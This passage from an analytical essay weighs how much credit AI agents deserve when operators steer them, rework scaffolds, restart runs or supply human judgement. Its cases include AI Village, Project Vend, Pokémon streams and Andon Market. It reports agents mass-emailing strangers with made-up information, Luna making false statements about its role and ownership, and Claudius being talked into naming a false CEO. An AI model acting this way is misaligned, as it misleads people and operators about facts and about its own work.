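The next day Tekofsky urged the agents to think beyond posting links and to "apply all your creativity". Over the rest of the campaign they made two YouTube videos, two games and a poem that would unlock at $500. One persistent supporter's advice probably influenced this work more than Tekofsky's general message did, because it was specific enough to act on. The supporter had suggested making a game and had told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. AI Digest's summary, which a Claude model wrote, comes close to crediting Tekofsky's message instead.

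The fundraiser stood at about $300 when Binksmith corrected the target, and closed at $510. The new target, the push, the supporter and the extra days could all have contributed to the last $210, and a single run isn't enough to separate their effects.

AI Digest prints a standard line next to its kickoff messages from this period, saying that the agents have since worked "almost entirely autonomously". Measured by number of actions, that is accurate in this case, because the staff sent a handful of messages in three weeks while the agents took thousands of steps, but the line leaves out what those messages changed.

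### Permission to contact strangers

Binksmith introduced the approval tool for messages to strangers along with the corrected target. The rule behind the tool was a response to several months of bad outreach.

In October 2025 the agents emailed more than 50 charities and similar organisations while trying to reduce global poverty. Nobody replied, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). That autumn four Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information, and the agents had invented most of the addresses.

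In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the Village's logs to reconstruct an incident from the week of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and wrote to him on Christmas Day to thank him for his life's work. Pike was furious, and two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly. On 26 December Binksmith told the agents to send no more unsolicited email. When they turned to open-source projects, he also ruled out comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. He told Willison that the change should probably have come sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty.

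Binksmith says the staff now approve a message if it should provide substantial value to the recipient, a test the agents kept failing because they overestimated that value or ignored it.

When staff must approve an agent's actions, they contribute by refusing bad ones, which makes the agent's judgement look better than it is. Suppose an agent proposes ten emails and the staff refuse the four that would have annoyed people. Outsiders see six decent emails, and only someone who can see the refused requests knows that the agent proposed four bad ones.

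The rule can also hold agents back. Partway through the 2026 fundraiser, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that several requests were still waiting for review, and that the team was meanwhile posting where it already had permission, including sites built for AI agents. In a three-week campaign, an unanswered request has much the same effect as a refusal. The agents had already met this problem on 26 December, when they asked Binksmith to approve a website where people could request help. They checked their mail all afternoon but got no answer before the week's goal ended. In April, a bug in the new tool also lost the first day's requests.

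Tekofsky found that most of the 2026 promotion went to other AIs, not people, and attributes this to the agents having spent the week before talking to outside agents. The approval rule is a plausible second reason, since the agents needed permission to write to a person but not to an AI outside the Village.

The veto on cold emails probably cost little in donations, since more than 50 emails about poverty had brought no replies and the kindness campaign had brought one warm reply. The effect of restricting posts on sites like Reddit is harder to judge. In the first fundraiser, before any such rule existed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and sent out a press release. More freedom might have brought in more donors, or led to another round of complaints and put donors off. Either way, the 2026 result shows what the agents could raise under that restriction, and comparisons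 with 2025 should mention it.

Besides objecting to bad emails, Willison thinks a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Requiring staff approval partly addresses this objection, since a person now decides whether each message goes out, but the agent still chooses whom to write to and what to say. The staff therefore share responsibility for every message they approve and for the donations that follow from it.

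### AI Digest's policy on intervening

The staff send one to four steering messages in a typical week. Binksmith says they strongly avoid intervening because they want to see what the agents do on their own, but they write when they have to pause the Village for a technical fix. They sometimes write when the agents are confused about their surroundings for a good reason, such as the staff forgetting to explain something. They also sometimes step in when the agents stray far from the goal, though they often leave them alone to see where they end up.

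These exceptions are sensible, and most concern obstacles that have little to do with ability, but some actual messages don't fit them. When Tekofsky asked for more creativity in April 2026, the agents were pursuing the goal in a dull way, but they hadn't strayed from it and weren't confused about their surroundings. The corrected target fits better, if the exception for reasonable confusion covers facts about the previous year. The park instruction fits none of the exceptions, but it dates from 2025, when the staff expected the agents to need much more help, so it doesn't show that the staff broke the later policy.

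The figure of one to four also excludes advice in the kickoff, approvals and refusals of outreach, and changes to the agents' standing instructions, such as the ban on unsolicited email that the staff added in December. It counts each message equally, so Binksmith's instruction about the park would count the same as a reminder to stop waiting around.

### The client and the contractor

There is a good argument that an agent deserves no less credit because an operator set its goal. A client tells a builder what to build and how much to spend, but the builder still built the house. Charities give briefs to fundraisers and editors give assignments to reporters without claiming to have done the work.

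The argument holds for the work itself, but not when a claim of success covers something the client decided. If the client specified a slate roof and it lasts a century, the client deserves some of the credit for its durability. Binksmith's advice to pick a recognisable charity was a similar specification. It doesn't affect the claim that the agents raised $510, but it would be false, or at least unproven, to say that they worked out that a famous charity would attract donors.

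An operator could also make its agents appear more capable by setting only easy goals. Operators learn from each goal what their agents can do, so a string of successes on later goals would be weaker evidence than it looks. AI Digest doesn't seem to have done this. When the agents proposed a story, the staff nudged them towards something harder.

The comparison is weakest once the client starts visiting the site. Suppose a builder's job includes finding the land, but he has found none after 25 days and the client tells him to build in the back garden. He hasn't done the whole job, but he still deserves credit for the house. The 2025 agents are in his position. They didn't find somewhere to meet, which was part of their goal, but they did nearly everything else.

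The comparison can also count against the agents, because people expect a good contractor to question a bad brief. A contractor hired to spread kindness would probably have asked, before sending a hundred thank-you emails, whether the recipients wanted them. The staff share the blame because they wrote a goal that rewarded volume. But the agents were free to ask, and they stopped sending the emails only after people complained.

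## Changed tools, swapped models and restarts

The scaffold is part of an agent, so fixing it changes the agent itself, while a steering message changes what the agent knows. If the operators rewrite the tools or replace the model on the 20th day of a run, one agent did the work of the first 19 days and another does the rest. The change is easy to miss because the name, the bank balance and the saved notes may stay the same. During the Village's first fundraiser, the staff replaced three of the four original models, so most of the agents at the end had not been there at the start.

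Suppose a game has ten obstacles. An agent clears the first four and gets stuck at the fifth, the developer adds a tool, and the new agent clears the other six. Neither agent has cleared all ten. The new agent could probably have cleared the first four, but nobody has tested it on them. It also benefited from the old agent's failure, because the developer built the tool after seeing where the old agent got stuck. The run shows that the model can finish the game while a developer watches and adds tools, which is a weaker claim than "the model finished the game".

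### Project Vend's second phase

In December 2025 Anthropic published the results of a second phase of Project Vend, the office shop that had lost money in its first month. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, now reliably found suppliers, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. But a lot had changed in the meantime:

| Change | What it could explain |
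|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5, in place of Sonnet 3.7 | Any of the improvements |
| Rewritten instructions, including an order to check price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices, fewer sales at a loss, fewer discounts |
| A database of customers, suppliers and orders | Fewer muddled orders |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Fewer sales at a loss |
| A web browser and deeper supplier research | Cheaper stock, realistic delivery times |
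| Payment links, so that customers could pay before Claudius ordered | Fewer unpaid orders |
| Tools for feedback forms and reminders | Fewer forgotten tasks |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, as "CEO" | Fewer discounts and free items |
| A third agent, Clothius, for custom merchandise | Profit on clothing and other branded goods |
| A laser etching machine, which Andon Labs bought | Profit on engraved tungsten cubes |
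| A second machine in San Francisco, and new ones in New York and London | More sales, new customers |
| Customers who had tired of haggling | Fewer discounts |

Anthropic didn't train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against trickery, so neither explains the improvement. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself and had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic doesn't report how often people refused, so an outsider can't tell how much of the better buying was Claudius's own judgement.

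Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases aren't clearly separated, because it kept changing the setup throughout. Its performance chart marks when the customer database and the new machines arrived, but the dates show only the order of events. The profit figures also combine all the locations. If the shops make money on average, combining them reduces the number of losing weeks even if no shop has improved, because a normal week in San Francisco can offset a bad order in London.

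After the first phase, Anthropic expected both more capable models and better scaffolding to help the shop. The shop did improve, but Anthropic changed both at once, so the same chart is consistent with crediting the whole improvement to either the new models or the database.

Seymour Cash, the CEO, set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided on its requests for lenient treatment of customers. After Seymour Cash started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. The CEO refused over a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many. Turning down roughly one request in nine can't remove 80% of the discounts, unless nearly all the refusals were about discounts and nearly all the approvals were about something else. Claudius may have asked for fewer discounts because it now needed approval. But Anthropic also credits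 better prompts with curbing unwise discounts, and says it helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Under the CEO, refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. A refund costs the shop the full price and a discount only part of it, so without the dollar amounts we can't tell whether the shop became less generous overall. Anthropic concludes that the business may have made money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it". The CEO ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic later reduced this with more aggressive prompting, another change to the setup.

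Anthropic is more confident about the forced procedures, which it counts among the most effective changes. The evidence is also better, because the steps from cause to result are visible. Claudius used to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery time immediately. Once it had to look them up first, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Claudius did the checking, but Anthropic required it, and knowing when to check is a large part of a shopkeeper's skill.

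The operators also had to step in at least once to restore the setup. While employees were voting on a name for the CEO, one of them convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a suggestion from a colleague, Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the actual CEO, and the operators had to give the job back to Seymour Cash. A profit chart can't show what would have happened to prices if they hadn't intervened.

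Anthropic later handed Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. Both setups had similar customers, but the reporters were trying to break the shop, so the test is better evidence of how well the setups resisted tricks than of how they handled ordinary trade. The second phase supports the claim that the shop went from losing money to mostly profitable weeks while its operators kept improving it. Better models probably contributed too, but nobody has measured by how much.

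### Gemini's first game of Pokémon

The public Pokémon streams show repairs more clearly, because viewers could watch the developers make them. In early 2025 David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began streaming Claude playing Pokémon Red, a 1990s role-playing game in which the player crosses towns, mazes and caves and wins battles to collect badges. On 28 March Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the almost identical Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model.

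Zhang was still building the scaffold, which Pokémon developers call a "harness", and the purpose of the first run was to show that process live. He made several changes along the way:

- On 14 April he added a pathfinder, another copy of Gemini whose only job was to plan routes by working through a search algorithm in its head. With it the agent got through a maze in the Rocket Hideout that had defeated it, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post from the time of the first run.
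- He edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because he had noticed that this led to hallucinations.
- In Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles and was making slow progress on the others. Zhang added another copy of Gemini with a prompt explaining how boulders move.
- He told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.
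- He limited its use of items for escaping from caves, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*.

In his notes on the stream, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang argues that none of this was cheating. He counts specific hints as help and says he gave only one, about the key, which he excuses by pointing to a bug in the original game. He considered giving Gemini an external walkthrough but decided against it. He doesn't count changes that improved its general reasoning as help, nor the map that fills in as Gemini explores, since human players build such maps in their heads.

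The list of hints may be incomplete. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Zhang also told Gemini directly to stay on one floor of the Rocket Hideout and solve the maze there, but Gemini left the floor anyway. Omitting an instruction the agent ignored is fair in a list of what contributed to the result, but less fair in a list of what the developer tried.

Gemini struggled to read the Game Boy's screen, so it relied mostly on the scaffold, which pulled information from the game's memory and turned it into text. When Zhang removed all the images for part of the game, the model played about as well as before. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. In the same scaffold, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse and often failed to find even simple routes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written most of the prompts for the pathfinder and the boulder tool. Zhang mainly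 contributed to those tools by noticing that the agent needed them.

### The second run

Zhang's second run took 406.5 hours, almost exactly half as long. *Gemini 2.5* presents it as "fully autonomous", with a scaffold that stayed fixed from start to finish. It is much better evidence than the first run, because one unchanged agent played the whole game. The halved time is harder to interpret, for several reasons:

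- The finished scaffold was available from the first hour.
- Zhang used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- He told the model to play like someone new to the game. Earlier it had wasted many hours looking for tea, an item that exists only in later remakes. Google thinks the new prompt prevented some errors of this kind but may have cost the model useful knowledge in a few critical places.
- The second run also went through a difficult optional dungeon, which added to its time.

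Luck could also account for some of the difference. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (*The PokeAgent Challenge*, 2026) ran five models in the same scaffold up to the first major battle of Pokémon Emerald. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took under six and a half hours in its fastest run and almost 21 in its slowest, though nothing had changed between runs. Luck should even out more over a whole game, but one run on each side can't show how much of the halving came from the new scaffold.

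Zhang didn't intervene in the second run, but he had wiped only the agent's memory, and the scaffold still contained what he had learned from the first run. He had built the boulder tool after watching the same model struggle with the same boulders. By the convention that anything in place at the start of a run is part of the agent, the tool belongs to the agent. But the run doesn't show how the agent would do in a game that its developer hadn't already watched it play.

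### Claude's year of attempts

Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions, and some people took this as a sign that Gemini was the better model. But when asked on Reddit why Gemini was doing so much better, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." Hershey had kept Claude's scaffold simple on purpose and said he had tried not to "hyper engineer" it. Claude's navigation tool could only move the character to a point on the current screen, while Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route across half a map.

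Hershey also made changes, usually when a new model arrived. The LessWrong user Joshua Levine quotes the stream's change notes for Claude Opus 4.5, which list two of them. Hershey made the navigation tool avoid floor tiles that spin or teleport the character, and made the software wait for the character to stop moving before sending the next screenshot. According to Zhang's notes, Claude's scaffold had also been refined before streaming began, and viewers didn't see those changes.

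Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Hershey had given it a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots, and let it press more buttons at a time. But he had also removed some help in recent versions, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first, some hints about the graphics and some general advice.

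Opus 4.7 could see the switches that had given older models trouble even without the zoom tool, though it needed the tool to read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout. The post therefore credits the model's better vision. A commenter objects that Opus 4.6 could also see the switches but dismissed them as floor decoration, which would mean that the improvement was in reasoning. Chance also helped, because Opus 4.7 had thrown away an item that earlier versions used to escape from caves when they got confused, which reset the puzzles. Running Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold would help settle this, but according to the post, no such run is known. Even when a model hardly uses a tool, it is unclear how much credit the tool deserves until someone tests the model without it.

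In June 2026 Anthropic removed nearly all the aids. Its video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows a newer model finishing a remake of the game from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Months earlier, Karten and colleagues had reported that no model made real progress in their speedrunning contest without a sophisticated scaffold. Without the aids, far less of the result can be due to clever programming. But Anthropic published no scaffold code, step count, cost or number of attempts, as the blogger qingze points out in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. Of these, the number of attempts matters most for judging the model's reliability.

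Researchers have also started to test models under constant conditions. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models that Karten and colleagues ran in a single scaffold, at about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the game frames a model takes to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,000 and Grok 4.6 477,000, while the human record is about 40,000. Unlike the streams, these tests can show how much difference a change of model makes. But they cover only the opening of a game, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can keep going for weeks.

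### A second scaffold in the AI Village

AI Digest checked its own scaffold by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village and running it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. Over four months, the staff didn't notice a major difference between the two copies. Binksmith concludes that the Village's scaffold is unlikely to be holding the models back much, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

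This is a better comparison than anything in Project Vend, because the model was the same and both copies worked in the same Village over the same months. It suggests that the agents' results don't depend much on AI Digest's engineering, so the staff deserve little extra credit for choosing this scaffold over a good general-purpose one. But Binksmith reports an impression, without scores. Each scaffold was tested with only one copy, and the copies may have influenced each other, since agents in the Village talk and share work. A comparison like this would catch a scaffold that doubled an agent's output but could easily miss one that added 20%.

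The result also doesn't carry over to specialised scaffolds. Binksmith expects these to do better in most fields, and evidence from Pokémon supports this. When Karten and colleagues tried general coding scaffolds, including Claude Code, on Pokémon, the agents struggled to stay coherent over thousands of decisions.

Even the Village's scaffold differs slightly between models. Gemini agents kept using several tools at once and clicking buttons without first looking up their coordinates, so they get extra reminders not to. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so the staff gave it only a command line and a script for reading email. It sometimes asks other agents to click on things for it.

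### Restarts as selection

If a run fails and the operators start again, the final success says less about the agent than it seems to. With a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds one time in five fails five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. So an operator willing to try five times has about a 0.67 chance of getting a success to show.

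| Attempts | Agent that succeeds 20% of the time | Agent that succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

If the operator might have made five attempts and reported only the best, one success rules out only success rates below about 1%, whereas a success on a single attempt rules out rates below 5%. The operator can easily fix this by reporting the failures. "It worked on the fifth try" suggests a success rate of around 20%, which may be impressive for a hard task.

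Restarting from a saved position inflates a claim even more than restarting from the beginning. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. It completes all four in a single attempt about 6% of the time, and three full attempts raise the chance of a success to about 18%. If the operator saves the position after each stage and allows up to three tries at each one, the agent has an 87.5% chance of getting through a stage and a 59% chance of getting through all four. Readers told only that the agent completed the task can't tell whether it did so in one attempt, over several full attempts or with saved positions.

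An agent's own retries are different because the time they take is included in the result. Gemini needed 17 attempts to get two required items from the Safari Zone in its first run and five in its second. All 22 attempts were part of the game, and their time is included in the totals of 813 hours for the first run and 406.5 for the second.

Some restarts don't inflate an agent's results. Zhang started his second run on 17 May 2025, then reset it on 22 May so that it would start together with a new Claude run, which viewers had asked for. *Gemini 2.5* gives 22 May as the starting date. Zhang would presumably have reset the run for this reason even if it had been going well. He also made what he calls minor improvements to the scaffold, although the same notes say that prompts and tools stayed the same.

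Hershey's resets are harder to classify. He started again when Opus 4.6 came out, two weeks after Opus 4.5 had reached Victory Road and got stuck. The reset ended a run that was going badly, though Opus 4.5 might eventually have found its way out. But he streamed the runs publicly, so anyone can see that at least four earlier Claude models had tried before Opus 4.7 succeeded. The formula doesn't apply directly to those attempts, because each model was a different agent with a different chance of success.

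Operators can also choose which agents stay in a run. Binksmith says the staff have, on rare occasions, retired agents that struggled with the scaffold or kept disrupting the others. That is a sensible way to run a team, but it raises average performance without any agent getting better.

Some tests openly allow retries. In one setting of *SpeedrunBench*, the models start from a recording of Opus 5's run and get 200 iterations to reach the first badge faster. The test's description gives the number of iterations, so the result is clearly not a first attempt.

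### Telling a repair from a solution

Developers can reply that fixing bugs is ordinary engineering. A technician who replaces an accountant's keyboard gets no credit for the accountant's work. If an agent's screenshots arrive too early, its results reflect that fault rather than what its model can do. Zhang's point about Claude's refinements before streaming strengthens the reply. If only public fixes counted against an agent, developers would make their fixes in private, and outsiders would learn less.

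This is a good reason to make many of the changes above. But "bug" can cover almost anything that stops an agent from succeeding, including the agent's own poor judgement. A workable rule depends on what the operators claim afterwards. A change is a *repair* if the agent still has to make every decision that the claim credits to it, and a *solution* if the change makes any of those decisions for the agent.

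| Change | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the character to stop before taking a screenshot | Claude found its way through the maze | Repair: Claude still chooses the route |
| Telling Gemini to talk to the character twice | Gemini worked out how to get the key | Solution |
| Showing Claudius what it paid for its stock | Claudius set profitable prices | Repair: Claudius still sets the prices |
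| Ordering Claudius to check costs before quoting | Claudius learned to check its costs | Solution |
| Reminding Gemini agents how to click | The agents organised an event | Repair |
| Reminding Gemini agents how to click | Gemini can use a computer without guidance | Solution |

The reminder about clicking appears twice because the same change can be harmless to one claim and invalidate another. Calling the flaw behind the hint about the key a "bug" isn't enough to excuse the hint, because the flaw was in the game, not in Zhang's scaffold, and every child who played the original had to get past it too. Zhang excuses the hint on the grounds that the game's makers corrected the flaw in a later edition.

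A fault in the scaffold can also become a test that the agent passes. On one road in Pokémon Blue, the ground pushes the player south. Zhang's software pressed buttons too slowly to escape from two of the tiles, so Gemini got trapped in a way that a human player never would. After four hours of trying other things, Gemini escaped by using a move that flies the player to another town. If Zhang had fixed the timing, he would also have removed some of the best evidence in the run that Gemini could solve a problem that its training data didn't answer.

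The boulder tool is a borderline case. Its prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a plan, but Gemini still had to find the pushes. Gemini had already solved two of the puzzles alone, so the tool may mainly have saved time. But it was Zhang who noticed that the agent was making no progress and that the puzzles needed a separate, concentrated effort. Whether an agent can notice this itself is one of the things a long run is supposed to test. Gemini can be credited with finding the solutions to the last two puzzles, but not with getting itself unstuck.

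An operator who changes the agent's setup during a run can carry on and divide the claim at the date of the change, as Google's report does when it says that Gemini solved two puzzles before it got the tool. For a shop with real stock and customers, that is usually the only practical choice. A game can also be restarted. Zhang's policy for his second run was to intervene only if a limitation in the system left Gemini permanently stuck, and then to improve the scaffold and start again from the beginning. Any run that finishes under this policy is the work of a single unchanged agent. But every reset is another attempt, so the claim has to include the number of resets and what he changed at each one.

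## Work done by people the agent hires or is given

An agent in a public experiment can't stack a shelf or pour coffee, and a person usually has to sign its contracts. Some of the people who do this work take orders from the agent and some from the operators, and many also make their own decisions. How much their help reduces the agent's credit depends mostly on whether they supplied labour or judgement.

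*Human hands* means work that the agent specified and a person carried out. *Human judgement* means decisions that affected the outcome and that the agent didn't make. Either can make a result human-driven, since a shop can't sell anything until someone unlocks the door. But only human judgement replaces something the agent was supposed to do itself.

One way to tell whether a helper supplied labour or judgement is to imagine another competent person in their place with the same instructions. If the result would hardly change, the helper supplied only labour, as in unlocking the door at ten o'clock. Coping with an agent that forgot to order bread takes judgement, because one barista might buy some next door and another might take sandwiches off the menu.

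A person who signs a contract for the agent may only be lending a legal name, or may also be checking the agent's choice by reading the contract and being willing to refuse a bad one. The signed contract looks the same in both cases.

### Andon Market

In the first Project Vend shop, Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, where Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, chose its own workers. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

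Two foreign-language reports give the fullest account of who did what: bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg, and Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays The New York Times. Together with Luna's own description of its approvals, they give this division of labour:

| Matter | Who decided | Who did the work |
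|---|---|---|
| Premises | Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month |
| Permits | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Stock, prices and branding | Luna | Luna ordered; clerks shelved |
| Decoration | Luna | Contractors whom Luna found on Yelp, briefed by phone and paid |
| Hiring | Luna | Luna wrote the adverts and held the interviews; Andon Labs is the legal employer |
| Personnel matters, such as pay for a shift that Luna cancels | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
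| New opening hours, large purchases, changes of policy | Luna proposes, Andon Labs approves | Luna and the clerks |

Luna therefore deserves much of the credit for the shop. It found the contractors and clerks and told them what it wanted, and they mostly carried out its instructions. Luna also deserves the blame for its bad choices. It kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale. Scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

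### What the shop lost, and whose loss it was

Reports put the shop's first losses at about $13,000, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the same figure as money Luna had spent. A new shop buys stock before it sells any, so spending isn't the same as loss.

The later figures are worse. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that cites TIME, reports a balance of $61,186 after five months. In September, an SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found nobody else in the shop. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), screens there showed about $60,000 left, and sales fell far short of what the AI model cost to run. When an IEEE Spectrum writer visited, a clerk was about an hour into his shift, and two customers had come in without buying anything. Two visits are a small sample, but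 the balance also suggests that the shop is doing badly.

The shop may have lost even more than the fall in its balance, which was $38,814 over five months. Rent for that period was $37,500. If Luna's account paid it, all other costs, including wages of $22 to $24 an hour, exceeded sales by only about $1,300. That is hard to believe of a shop with so few customers, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills separately.

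The rent is about $250 a day, and Luna had no say in it. Luna estimated that the shop must earn about $500 a day to break even. If Luna meant sales, the estimate is far too low, because at its target margin of about 35%, $500 of sales would leave only $175, less than the rent. If Luna meant profit before rent and wages, the shop needs to sell over $1,400 of goods a day. A good human manager might also have struggled to sell that much in candles and board games.

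Luna chose the candles and the games, but the people who signed the lease are responsible for part of the loss, because Luna couldn't have chosen a cheaper street or a web shop instead. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the losses to the AI's decisions alone.

### Who noticed the mistakes

In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it had kept reordering bottled water without asking whether the shop needed any. When Leah Stamm, who handles approvals at Andon Labs, asked it to think about the order, Luna realised that the shop had tap water and cancelled. Luna made the decision, but only because Stamm had questioned the order. Similarly, Luna scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours and changed the staffing after a discussion with the team.

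Stamm also once told Luna to stop deferring to her, do the analysis and make the decision. Luna's decisions after that were its own, but it might not have made them without her instruction. Stamm therefore contributed something, though it's hard to say how much.

The clerks use their judgement too. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk Felix Carson to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he told IEEE Spectrum. He described Luna as an AI with a checklist, but he also called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

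Carson has a point about opening hours, when he deals with whatever comes up. But he didn't choose the stock, the prices or his colleagues, and a clerk in any shop could say much the same about a manager who works elsewhere.

### The claim that no human decides

Descriptions of Andon Labs' businesses often imply that they have no human decision-makers. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, has the headline "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Fortune (2026) described the premise of the vending machine at Anthropic as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input". But according to Anthropic, that agent had to check with a person before every purchase in the shop's second phase.

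The profile may be describing a goal, since it also says that the company is "building" such an organisation. It is false as a description of Andon Market, because people chose the premises, the budget, the goal and the model, and Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they will replace the model whenever a better one comes out.

The narrower claim that Luna makes everyday decisions without anyone approving them first could be true. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that no human had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to the rota. It was answering a Hacker News commenter who had asked for logs of human and AI decisions. The SFGate reporter, however, thinks people have to rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes. Luna later told Sherwood News that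 it makes everyday decisions itself and that the big ones go to Andon Labs for approval.

That is plausible, but Luna's statements aren't reliable. The commenter asked for logs but got a description instead. In the Sherwood interview, Luna claimed to own the shop and later said that Andon Labs owned all of it. It also promised to call the reporter back, although it can't make outgoing calls.

The founders say in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they are "monitoring every interaction". Nobody at Andon Labs should get credit for a good order just because they saw it go through. But because the founders can also step in, they have a say in which mistakes last, and they let the toilet-seat covers through and stopped the water.

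### The dismissal in August 2026

Andon Labs announced on 14 August that an AI boss, Luna, had fired a human employee, the first such case to the company's knowledge. Newspapers repeated the claim, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) called Luna a "store manager" that "fires human employee". But the company conceded in the same announcement that it had prompted Luna to act, writing that "Luna needed a nudge from us" (quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, 2026).

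The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's report, Luna had written a staff handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would bring dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but never acted on the worker's contract.

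Andon Labs' staff raised the matter, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A staff member told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after more prompting Luna agreed to dismissal.

The staff may have supplied a missing fact, or they may have kept asking until they got the answer they expected. On the first reading, Luna applied its own rule correctly both times, since the handbook called for a formal warning if Luna didn't know about any earlier ones and dismissal once it did. On the second, the questions themselves led Luna to the answer. An agent can easily guess what its bosses have in mind when they bring up one worker's record, ask whether that worker still fits and return to the subject after a mild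 answer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, leans towards the second reading. The exact wording of the messages would settle which is right.

Andon Labs is the legal employer, so it had the final say. Its people reviewed Luna's recommendation to fire the worker and carried it out, but they could have refused. The company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna had written in April that it could "technically" fire employees, but in this case it could only recommend doing so. Accounts differ on who told the worker. Barmann writes that Luna did, while Pirate Wires reports that Luna thought a conversation would be best, so a person had to have it.

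Without the nudge, Luna would probably have kept the worker on for some time, since it hadn't acted after 17 late arrivals. Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna did notice some problems by itself. For example, when the same worker announced a trip to the shops with nobody else there to watch the store, it wrote back "STOP". But it showed poor judgement right after the dismissal, when it recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

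Andon Labs' staff raised the matter with Luna and reminded it of a rule it had written. Luna recommended dismissal under that rule, and Andon Labs then dismissed the worker. Saying "AI fires human" credits Luna with noticing the matter and making the final decision, but people did both.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease and provided a little over $21,000. Andon Labs staff told Mona to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them.

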